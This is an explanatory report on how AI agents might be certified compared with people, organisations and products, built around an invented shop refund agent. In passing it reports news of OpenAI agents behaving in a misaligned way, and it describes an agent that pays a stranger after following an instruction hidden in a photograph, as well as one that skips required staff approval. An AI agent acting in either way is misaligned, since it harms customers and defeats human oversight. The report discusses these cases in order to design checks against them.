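# Certifying AI agents versus certifying people and organisations: methods and limits

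## How people, organisations and products are certified

Certification is a procedure in which an independent body checks a person, organisation or product against written requirements and, if they are met, formally states so. Welders, accountants, food factories and electric kettles all go through some form of it. AI agents are a recent and awkward addition because they share features with all three categories. An agent does work that an employee used to do, reaches its users as a product does, and depends partly on the organisation that runs it for its good behaviour. Designers of certificates for agents can therefore borrow from all three older traditions.

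An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks in several steps. For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customer-service messages. When a customer writes that a pair of boots arrived with a split sole, the agent looks up the order in the shop's database, checks the delivery date against the returns policy, asks for a photograph and then refunds the money through the payment system. It may refund up to $200 on its own but must pass larger refunds to staff. The exact model version, instructions, tools, data sources and permissions make up the agent's configuration. If the shop rewrites one paragraph of the instructions, or the model's supplier swaps in a new version, the agent has a different configuration, even though customers see the same chat window.

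Before trusting this agent with money, the shop wants to know that the agent will pay the refunds customers are owed and refuse the others, next month as well as today, and with customers it wasn't tested on. All certification involves inferring what will happen later from what an examiner saw. The certifier has different reasons for making that inference about people, organisations and products.

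### Certificates, licences, accreditation and attestation

A certificate is a statement by a body other than the maker or user that something met stated requirements. Every certificate has a scope, meaning the tasks, users and conditions it covers. For people, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines the scope as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the certified person can perform competently (*Conformity assessment*, 2026, the current edition of ISO/IEC 17024).

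A licence is legal permission, usually granted by a state, to do work that is otherwise forbidden. Practising medicine without a licence is illegal, but people may manage projects without a project-management certificate. Licences and certificates often work together, because a legislator can accept a certificate as proof that a person deserves permission. European law, for example, requires approval for people who weld pressure equipment, and *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from the Irish National Accreditation Board, describes certification by a recognised body as one way to get it. In other fields no law is involved, and firms seek certificates because customers prefer them. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts from aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other sectors. It reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession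 to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, and that principles, standards and methods of checking had to come first.

Accreditation is a check by a higher body that a certifier is competent and impartial. People also use the word loosely to mean certification itself, which causes confusion. A call centre might hold a certificate to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, while the firm that issued it would hold accreditation to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, the purpose of that standard is to assure that bodies which audit and certify organisations are competent to do so. ISO/IEC 17024 and ISO/IEC 17065 set equivalent requirements for certifiers of people and of products.

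An auditor's attestation is a signed professional opinion on claims that an organisation's management has made about the organisation. This kind of attestation is an accounting practice, and its best-known form in the software business is the SOC 2 report, described below. ISO uses "attestation" more broadly, for any formal statement that something meets requirements, including a certificate.

### Certifying a person

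Suppose a trade association wants to certify human refund clerks, whose work the shop's agent has taken over. Under ISO/IEC 17024, it needs a scheme before it can examine anybody, and the scheme starts from a job analysis. According to INAB, experts first identify the tasks needed for successful performance, then the competence each task requires, then any prerequisites. After that, they confirm how candidates will be assessed and what the examination will contain, and they set the interval and requirements for renewal. Representatives of the interested parties must take part, and no single interest may dominate. For refund clerks, that would presumably mean shops, consumer groups and the clerks themselves.

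The job analysis leads to an exam blueprint, which sets how much of the exam covers each part of the job. The association might give 40% of the marks to applying the returns policy, 25% to working out amounts, 20% to spotting fraud and 15% to knowing when to call a supervisor. Question writers then have a quota for each part, which keeps them from drifting towards whatever is easy to ask. Colleagues review the questions for ambiguity, and the certifier can try new questions on candidates before letting them count. The exam can be written, oral, practical or observational. A welder, for example, can weld a test piece.

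Next comes the pass mark. A round number such as 70% means little by itself, since a panel can make any exam easier or harder. Many certifiers use the Angoff method, which takes its name from William Angoff, an American specialist in testing who described it in 1971. A panel of people who know the job first agree on a picture of the borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to be let loose on customers. Each judge then goes through the exam and estimates, question by question, the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. Adding up one judge's estimates gives the score that the judge expects from the borderline candidate, and the average over the judges is the pass mark. Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

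| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this order still within the return period? | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| How much is due back on a discounted bundle? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Which of these claims looks fraudulent? | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Which case must go to a supervisor? | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| What if the bank has already reversed the payment? | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
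| Expected score | 3.30 | 2.90 | 3.40 | 3.20 |

The pass mark is 3.2 out of 5, or 64%. A candidate would need four right answers on this five-question exam, or 64 on a hundred-question exam with the same mix. Judge B is noticeably more pessimistic than Judge C. In practice, panels discuss such gaps, often look at how real candidates did on the questions, and then estimate again. Even after discussion, people are not very good at guessing probabilities for an imaginary person. The pass mark also applies to the total score, so a clerk who gets every fraud question wrong can pass by doing well elsewhere, unless the scheme sets a minimum for each part.

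An exam lasts a few hours and doesn't show how a clerk will treat an angry customer months into the job. Many schemes therefore add a period of supervised work. The supervisor sees the trainee handle hundreds of cases, including some that no question writer thought of, and can step in before a mistake reaches the customer. ISO/IEC 17024 does not require supervised work for every occupation, but it lets a scheme make education, training or work experience a prerequisite. Trainers, however, have an interest in their trainees' success. The final draft of the standard's current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), treats offering both training and certification within one organisation as a threat to impartiality. It bars trainers from examining their own trainees unless the certifier can show how it controls the conflict.

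The certificate is then valid for a fixed period, three years in INAB's description, after which the holder has to show continued competence. A scheme for people can include periodic monitoring, which ISO calls surveillance, during that time, but it doesn't have to. So a certifier may not check on a certified clerk at all between renewals.

Certifying a person means inferring, from an afternoon of exam answers and perhaps some months of supervised work, how they will handle years of cases that neither covered. How well exam scores predict later work has to be measured and varies by occupation, but there are general reasons to make this inference about people. Human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. A person who can explain the returns policy for boots can almost certainly apply it to sandals, and can still subtract when a customer writes in capital letters. The exam can be short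 because examiners already know so much about people in general. Most candidates also have years of schooling and work behind them, during which other people had the chance to notice serious faults.

The risk of personal consequences also discourages people from misconduct between a certifier's checks. A clerk who sends refunds to friends risks dismissal and prosecution, and a doctor or lawyer can be sued personally and struck off by a disciplinary body.

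The refund agent has no career or licence to lose, so the pressure has to be put on the shop or the supplier. ISO/IEC 17024 does not cover the agent, because ISO defines ability as a "person's capacity to perform a task". The 2026 edition adds requirements on artificial intelligence, but they concern certifiers who use AI in their own work, for instance to monitor candidates during an exam. The ISO draft requires these certifiers to validate the AI's outcomes with subject experts and provide human oversight.

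### Certifying an organisation

An organisation usually obtains a management system certificate, which certifies that it has and follows certain procedures, not that its products behave well. A call-centre company that answers refund requests for several shops could get one for its quality management. The audit would go roughly as follows, according to the clause-by-clause summary in the International Accreditation Service's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021).

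The company applies, stating the scope it wants, its sites and any work it has outsourced. In stage 1, the auditors review documents to check whether the company has written down its procedures, carries out internal audits and is ready for a visit. In stage 2, they interview staff on site, watch them work and go through records to check whether people follow the documented procedures and whether the procedures have the intended effect. The audit report must include a disclaimer that auditing is based on a sample of the available information.

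If an auditor draws 25 refund records at random and clerks mishandled 2% of all refunds, the chance that the sample contains no mishandled refunds is 0.98^25, or about 60%. With a sample of that size, the auditor will notice if staff ignore a procedure, but more often than not will miss occasional lapses in one they usually follow.

When auditors find that a company doesn't meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They may not suggest the cause or the solution, which keeps them from auditing their own advice later. The company must analyse the cause and correct the problem. Major nonconformities must be closed before certification, but for minor ones a plan is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to certify the company. After that, the certifier returns at least once each calendar year, with the first visit no more than twelve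 months after the decision. In the third year, it carries out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certifier and the company normally agree on audit dates in advance, but the certifier can also come at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements or refuses the visits.

Software companies often offer their customers a SOC 2 report instead of, or alongside, such a certificate. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 2 report can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). The company's management describes its system and asserts in writing that the description is fair and the controls are suitable,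 and an accountant gives an opinion on that assertion. There is no pass or fail result, so readers have to judge for themselves how much any exceptions listed in the long document matter. Generally, only readers who understand the company and its controls may use the report (Wolters Kluwer, 2022).

A Type 1 report describes the controls as of one date, whereas a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months. Suppose the shop has a rule that a supervisor must approve every refund above $200. For a Type 1 report on 30 June, the auditor checks that the rule exists on that day and that its design makes sense. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the auditor also samples large refunds from those months and looks for the approvals. In a similar example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, auditors sample employees who left during the period and confirm that the company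 cut off their access. A company can tidy up for one day, but keeping six months of records in order without following the rule is much harder. Neither report covers what happens after 30 June.

To certify an organisation, auditors use documents, interviews and a sample of records to infer what hundreds of employees will do until the next visit, including at sites the auditors never saw. This inference relies mainly on procedures staying stable. Staff have learned the routine, forms and software enforce parts of it, managers run internal audits between the certifier's visits, and changing all this takes months. The requirements also change slowly. According to the certifier DNV, firms certified to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 have until 30 September 2029 to move to the 2026 edition. Yearly visits suit that pace, but they suit the refund agent less well, because the shop can rewrite the agent's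 instructions at any time, even eleven months before the next visit.

Workplace safety is a good area for testing whether certified organisations perform better, because injuries are recorded in official registers. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) studied Danish workplaces between 2010 and 2018. OHSAS 18001 was the main standard for safety management systems before ISO 45001 replaced it. The researchers used insurance records of severe accidents to compare 805 workplaces that obtained certification with 12,297 similar ones that did not. Two years before they were certified, the workplaces in the first group already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, the ratio was almost unchanged at 0.85 (0.75 to 0.97). In this study,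 certified workplaces were safer, but there was no sign that holding the certificate made them safer still. The researchers could not tell whether safe workplaces choose to apply or whether workplaces improve while preparing for the audit, in which case certification would deserve some of the credit.

Other studies of safety certification have had mixed results. In the United States, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) also found that safer sites seek the certificate, but estimated that certification then cut injury and illness cases by a further 20%. In Ontario, *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 346 certified firms with 310 others. The rate of injuries that led to lost working time fell 28% more in the certified firms. The benefit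 was confined to construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that even there unmeasured differences between the firms may explain part of it. In Korea, *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between certified and matched uncertified workplaces, and pointed out that certification does not require a firm to achieve any particular safety result.

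There is decent, though not unanimous, evidence that certified workplaces are safer than average, but weaker evidence that certification makes them safer. A shop choosing between two call-centre contractors can still use certification to pick the better one. But a regulator can't rely on compulsory certification to reduce accidents, because much of the difference may come from safer workplaces choosing to get certified, and compulsion would remove that self-selection.

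### Certifying a product

Product certification comes closest to what most people imagine certification to be, because it involves testing the product itself. The certifier of an electric kettle, for example, boils specimens dry, drops them, measures the current that leaks through the handle and compares the results with a safety standard. Schemes differ in what else they require, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17065, reproduced in ANAB's *Conformity Assessment*. Some require only a type test, in which specimens represent the whole model. In others, the certifier repeats the tests later. The most thorough also assess the manufacturer's quality management, and afterwards take samples from both the production line and the open market, where the manufacturer cannot pick out good ones. The standard also covers processes and services, because its term "product" can include them, as BSI,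 the British standards body, explains.

Buyers of a certified product care about the result but not much about the procedure behind it, so the certifier carries more risk. According to the International Accreditation Service's course handbook, *Understanding ISO/IEC 17065:2013* (2023), liability for certification decisions may be much greater for products, depending on the scheme, than in testing, inspection or the certification of management systems, where certifiers bear very little.

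Tests on a handful of kettles can support conclusions about a million because the kettles are practically identical. They are made from the same drawings and materials on the same machines, so they behave alike under the same physical conditions. If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper thermostat, the tested kettles no longer represent those in the shops. Factory inspections and market samples exist largely to catch such changes, and the manufacturer must report changes that could affect conformity.

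The refund agent can be more uniform than any kettle, because every conversation can run on exactly the same configuration, without the small variations of a factory. But a language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so identical copies may give different answers to two customers with the same split sole. A fault in the configuration is present in every conversation, thousands of them at once, whereas a bad clerk could only have handled one queue. The supplier can also replace the model without retooling anything. A kettle meets a fairly short list of conditions that a safety standard can specify in advance, such as the amount of water, the voltage and somebody tripping over the cord. Customers can write anything they like to the refund agent, and some will write whatever they think will get them money.

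## Deciding what an agent certificate claims

Before anyone tests the refund agent, the certifier has to decide what the certificate will cover. It could cover the procedures of the company that develops the agent, the language model inside it, the agent's whole configuration, or the agent as one shop runs it. Buyers can easily confuse these. Sendbird, which sells AI agents, titled an announcement "Sendbird AI agent is ISO 42001 certified", although ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations' management systems. Certifiers know about this confusion. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* lets clients put its mark for such certificates on websites, vehicles and business cards, but not on products.

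### Procedures, model, configuration or deployment

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies the approach of ISO 9001 to companies that develop, provide or use AI. A company must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, and assess their effects on individuals, groups and society. It must also train its staff, monitor results, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. According to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, an annex offers 38 controls (measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk) grouped under nine objectives. The certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to the general rules for such certifiers.

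The standard leaves a lot to the company. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC (2023), the organisation sets its own AI objectives. It may omit controls listed in the annex if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability. According to a note to the definitions, controls may not always have the intended effect. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, by the industry group AIQI Consortium, says that the certificate may cover a single department and that a new company may be able to get one before it is fully operational. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

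So a company can meet the requirements for certification and still supply an unreliable agent. Suppose the refund agent's supplier sets an objective of mishandling fewer than 3% of requests. It measures the rate every month, finds 2.6%, discusses the figure at a management meeting and files the minutes. An auditor would find a working management system. But the agent would still mishandle 26 of every thousand requests, when the shop might have wanted no more than five.

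OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a case where the two are easy to confuse. Its *Security & privacy* page lists an ISO/IEC 42001 management system that covers its consumer and business AI products and models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company disclosed four more incidents in which its agents had misbehaved, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical, and it didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. OpenAI's page gives no date for the certification, and the agents may have been outside its scope, so the incidents can't be counted as failures of a certified system. But a certificate of this type wouldn't have ruled them out either, because the auditor checks that a company has a process for dealing with incidents, and a company with such a process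 can still have them.

European law sets separate requirements for AI systems and their providers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, explains that the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems themselves, in line with other product legislation. The Act also requires providers to have a quality management system, but the Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that requirement. The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies to write a new standard.

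A certificate for the model alone would leave out much of what can go wrong with refunds, though it would be convenient because hundreds of companies may build agents on the same model. A model by itself cannot pay anybody. Once it has a payment tool, it poses a very different risk with a vague returns policy and a limit of $2,000 per order than with a clear policy and a limit of $200. Test results for the model are useful as evidence about one component, much as a kettle maker might buy thermostats that somebody else has already tested.

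The supplier and the shop want different things from the remaining part of the claim, the configuration. The supplier would like to certify the agent once and sell it to 300 shops, but each shop connects its own order database and returns policy, which are part of the configuration. A supplier's certificate would have to state which differences it allows, for example any returns policy that follows a given template. The shop wants to know about the agent it actually runs, including whether its staff answer when the agent passes them a case. Microsoft makes a similar distinction even for management system certificates. It holds one covering Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, but its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells customers who need certification for their own use of Copilot to engage an assessor for their own controls and implementation.

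For a shop about to hand its payment system to an agent, a certificate for the agent as deployed is the most informative and the most expensive. The certifier can use the supplier's certificate to avoid repeating part of the work, provided it also tests what the shop has added.

### Writing the claim

"The refund agent is reliable" is too vague to test. A usable claim has to identify the configuration and the scope, define a failure, sort failures by severity, set a tolerated rate for each class, and give a confidence level and an expiry date. Here is one written out in full, with invented figures, for a shop that receives up to 30,000 refund requests a month:

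| Part | The claim for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version of 1 October 2026; instructions of 3 November 2026; read access to orders and delivery dates; returns policy no. 7; permission to refund up to $200 per order |
| Scope | Refund requests in English, by text or photograph, from customers in the United States who bought clothing or shoes; at most 30,000 requests a month; staff handle everything else |
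| Failure | The agent's handling of a request departs from the returns policy, its instructions or its permissions |
| Minor failures: at most 3% of requests | The agent demands unnecessary evidence, or passes staff a case that it should have settled |
| Wrong decisions: at most 0.5% | The agent refuses a refund that the policy grants, or pays one of up to $200 that the policy excludes |
| Serious failures: at most 0.01% | The agent pays more than $200 on an order without staff approval, pays someone other than the buyer, or reveals another customer's data |
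| Confidence level | 95% for each of the three limits |
| Assumption | Requests arrive in roughly the same mix as in September to November 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or the first change to the configuration if that comes earlier |

The scope has to include mundane details such as language and volume. All schemes for agents need a defined scope, including AIUC-1, a standard written for them. It also helps to decide in advance what happens outside that scope. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) sets out a certificate format for predictive models, which are simpler than agents. The certificate specifies what the system should do instead of predicting when the conditions for validity fail, such as deferring to someone else. The refund agent's equivalent is the handover to staff.

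Failure is difficult to define. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) formalises it as a rule that takes a request and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if not. For the refund agent, the rule must also take in the payment record, because the agent can write a correct message and then refund the wrong amount. The definition must cover excessive caution too. If only wrong payments counted as failures, a useless agent that passed every case to staff would have none.

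Severity classes keep many harmless slips from hiding a few bad failures, or the reverse. With one overall limit of 3%, an agent could reveal a customer's address in one of every 50 conversations and still pass. The shop can also prevent some serious failures by ordinary means, such as payment software that blocks refunds above $200 per order until a member of staff logs in. The certifier can inspect that block directly and needs far fewer test conversations to trust it.

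The rates refer to an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of user, request and situation occurs in real use. The failure rate is the probability that a task drawn from that profile ends in a defined failure. Tests can only estimate this probability. If the agent makes four wrong decisions in 1,000 test requests, the observed rate is 0.4%, which is under the 0.5% limit, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%. This upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at the stated confidence level, has to be below 0.5% before the certifier can support the claim. Under this rule, if the true rate were above the limit, the tests would wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time. Supporting the limit of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of test requests, even if the agent passes all of them.

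*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* reports a reliability level as its main figure, which estimates how often an agent's most frequent answer is right. The paper adds a 95% lower bound for cases that need a guaranteed minimum. But a shop that asks the agent once and sends customers that answer would need a claim about how often first answers are right.

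Marketing departments will most want to drop the line about assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines certificates that bound the probability that an agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. The paper says their main risk is that people read them as unconditional safety claims. They hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and the certified figure can change substantially when the assumptions do. The refund agent's certificate carries the same risk. After Christmas the agent will deal with many people returning presents that somebody else paid for. If the September to November mix contained few of them, the certified 0.5% is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in January.

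### Scale and shared faults

A clerk who handles 50 cases a day and gets 0.05% of them wrong makes one mistake every 40 working days, which most employers would be very happy with. If a supplier's refund agent has the same failure rate and handles a million tasks a day across all its customers, it fails 500 times a day, or more than 180,000 times a year.

One reason to require a lower error rate from an agent than from a clerk is that the agent's certificate covers every copy. If the agent handles a million cases a day, a certifier who wrongly passes it puts all of them at risk. The same work would take 20,000 clerks, who at the same error rate would also make 500 mistakes a day between them. But each clerk is certified separately, so an examiner who wrongly passes one puts only 50 cases a day at risk.

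Copies of an agent also share its faults, which an average failure rate conceals. Suppose 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, involve gift cards, and anyone learning the job has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the gift-card rule. Among 20,000 clerks, about 1,000 will misunderstand it, and together they will get about 500 gift-card cases wrong each day. If the agent has the same 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the expected number of mistakes is also 500 a day, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000, depending on whether the agent has understood the rule. A shop could hire enough people to correct 500 mistakes a day, but that team would need 20 days to correct one day's mistakes by the faulty agent.

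Real agents aren't simply right or wrong, since the same configuration may handle one gift card correctly and the next one badly. Shared faults also have an advantage, because once someone notices the misunderstanding, the supplier can correct every copy at once, whereas retraining 1,000 clerks means finding them first. There is still little public evidence about how far one fault spreads. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models. This gives an idea of how many organisations one developer's agents can reach, but doesn't show whether the cases had a common cause.

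The tolerated rate should therefore start from the number of failures that somebody can bear and put right:

tolerated failure rate = tolerated failures per day ÷ tasks per day

If the supplier and its customers can cope with 20 wrong decisions a day, the tolerable error rate is 0.002% at a million tasks a day, which is 25 times stricter than 0.05%. At 10,000 tasks a day, it is 0.2%. This is why the shop's claim has a ceiling of 30,000 requests a month. At that volume, the claim's limits allow 150 wrong decisions and three serious failures a month. Without the ceiling, the agent could handle ten times as many requests and cause ten times the damage without breaching the certificate.

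Even a strict limit on the average error rate does not protect against the gift-card problem, because the mix of requests can change. A fault that affects only 0.002% of requests will affect a far larger share if fraudsters discover it and tell each other. A careful certifier would also want separate limits for important kinds of request and a safeguard outside the agent, such as a payment system that stops all automatic refunds once the day's total reaches twice the usual amount.

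### As good as a person, or good enough?

Some certifiers would rather compare the agent with the people who did the work before. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes roughly this approach to self-driving cars. Its safety principles must aim for the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would otherwise be. By this standard, an agent that handles refunds would have to fail no more often than a competent clerk.

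The case for human parity is that the alternative to an imperfect agent is usually an imperfect person. If clerks mishandle 2% of refunds, a million requests a day produce 20,000 mistakes. A certifier who rejects an agent with an error rate of 0.05%, because 500 mistakes a day sounds terrible, leaves customers with 19,500 more mistakes a day than the agent would make. Parity also avoids an argument about what error rate is acceptable, since society has in a sense already accepted the human rate.

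Often nobody has measured the human error rate. For a fair comparison, the certifier must give clerks and the agent the same cases and have graders judge both without knowing which is which. It must also choose which clerk to use as the benchmark, since the average employee, the best one and the borderline candidate of the Angoff method would set quite different standards. An agent can also match people on average while failing in ways they don't. For example, it might never make a mistake in arithmetic, yet pay a stranger because it followed an instruction written in a photograph. Comparing each severity class separately helps with such differences, but not with shared faults, which a comparison of averages can't detect at all.

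An absolute limit is based on the severity of the harm instead of a human baseline. In aircraft certification, the best-known example, regulators expect a failure that would be catastrophic for a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they allow less serious failures to happen more often. If an agent gives a customer's address to an abusive former partner, the customer is no safer because clerks do this too. An absolute limit also stays the same if the clerks get worse, or if there are no clerks left to compare with. But somebody has to choose the number, and a number chosen out of caution can keep a worse human service going for years. If the limit is low enough, no affordable test can show that an agent meets it.

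For the refund agent, parity with human clerks seems a sensible minimum for minor failures and wrong decisions, because the shop can correct them cheaply and has clerks to compare with. Serious failures need an absolute limit, which may have to be stricter than anything clerks have achieved. The stricter limit is justified because one fault can recur in thousands of conversations before anyone notices. It would be unfair if the agent's failures were scattered like the clerks' failures.

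### Limiting what the agent may do alone

A certificate can also limit how much an agent does without asking anybody. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role:

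- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** Both plan and carry out parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent takes the lead but regularly asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
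- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

Autonomy in this sense is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has a low autonomy level if it must consult its user before every step. To get a certificate, the developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and then issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. If the agent was given a new tool or environment, the developer would have to repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change was small.

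Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, the evaluators repeat the tasks with more and more help from a user until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. This measures how much user involvement the agent needs to do well. A certifier would also want to know whether the agent ever fails to ask a question when it should. For example, a refund agent might need staff approval to get large refunds right, yet sometimes pay them without asking.

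A limit on autonomy is practical because ordinary software can enforce much of it, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. A level 4 agent can keep proposing wrong refunds, and the protection then depends on the person who approves them. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping, where users approve actions without really looking, as an unsolved problem at that level. Their levels also fit a personal assistant better than a shop's agent, because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer, who should not be the one approving a large refund. The certificate would therefore have to specify whose involvement counts.

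The refund agent doesn't have a single level anyway, because staff act as approvers for refunds above $200 and are closer to observers for smaller ones. This is an argument for certifying each task separately, as Zhang and Xu (2026) recommend in *Delegation Rights*. They study who should decide whether a person's AI agent may operate that person's account on a digital platform, and propose that platforms should not be allowed to refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. Because the certificate would limit a platform's right to refuse, its scope has to be narrow. Permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for them, and permission to summarise messages should not include permission to send any. Requirements should be stricter for taking action than for handling information, and stricter again when the action is irreversible, costly, legally significant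 or harmful to others if it goes wrong. Zhang and Xu present these rules as possible design features, not as results of their economic model. The rules are plausible mainly because an agent could otherwise easily earn a general certificate on easy tasks and then use it for dangerous ones.

The shop could then let the agent answer questions about deliveries after fairly light testing, and withhold the payment tool until there is enough evidence for the refund claim. But tasks in one conversation depend on each other. If the agent looks up an order, judges a photograph and makes a payment, and each task has a failure rate of up to 0.1%, as many as 0.3% of conversations may contain a failure. That limit holds only if each task's certified rate still applies when its input comes from the previous task. A forged label in the photograph, harmless when the agent only describes pictures, becomes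 dangerous when the description determines a payment. The certifier therefore has to test whole conversations as well as the separate tasks.

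## Whether exams written for people can test agents

A certifier with a claim to test might begin with the trade association's existing exam for refund clerks, which has a pass mark of 64%. The agent could sit it in a few minutes, and a current language model would very probably pass. Whether a pass is as good evidence of ability in an agent as in a clerk depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

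### Evidence that an exam is valid

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as clinical competence. Doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* what would count as evidence that such an exam works, and whether the same evidence exists for AI.

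An exam has content validity if its questions cover the job in sensible proportions. A medical exam full of questions on rare tropical diseases, with none on drug doses, would lack it, however well written each question was. Researchers check the USMLE partly by having people rate how clinically relevant its content is.

Criterion validity means that exam scores correlate with an outcome people care about outside the exam, such as whether patients survive. If the outcome comes later, researchers call this predictive validity.

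Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, such as a specialist exam that a doctor takes some years later. This evidence is easy to collect, but it is also easy to overrate, since two written exams may agree because both reward people who are good at written exams. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that in family medicine, licensing scores predicted later exam scores but did not correlate with supervisors' ratings.

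The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that all of this is evidence about whether a particular conclusion drawn from a score is justified. On this view, which Alaa and colleagues share, an exam isn't valid in itself. The same score could justify letting a medical graduate start supervised work without justifying the same for a chatbot.

### How well exams predict people's work

The evidence that exams are predictive is fairly good for doctors. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) linked the American Board of Internal Medicine certification exam scores of 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients) to 455,120 hospitalisations under Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. They allowed for differences in hospitals,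 patients and years of experience.

Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. About 3.5% of all patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. By 30 days the relative gap in mortality had shrunk to 3.5%, and exam scores no longer predicted readmissions.

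Scores on the licensing exam are also associated with patient mortality. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed 150,907 patients with one of five common conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia, who were treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score, about the distance from the middle of the group to the top sixth, was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). The study was done inside the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an obvious interest in the result, but Gray and colleagues found much the same with a different exam. Only about 5% of the variation in mortality was between doctors, so even a perfect exam could not have predicted much of it.

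In the Pennsylvania data, however, board certification itself made no significant difference once the researchers had allowed for exam scores and other factors. Older studies disagree. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes one of 101,251 heart-attack patients, in which certified doctors met the standards for good care more often but their patients did not have lower death rates. It also describes others in which certified doctors' patients did.

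Exams also miss things that supervisors notice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication were associated with what patients later said about the doctors, though Gray and colleagues found no link between supervisors' ratings and patients' deaths or readmissions. Someone choosing a doctor would want both exam results and supervisors' ratings.

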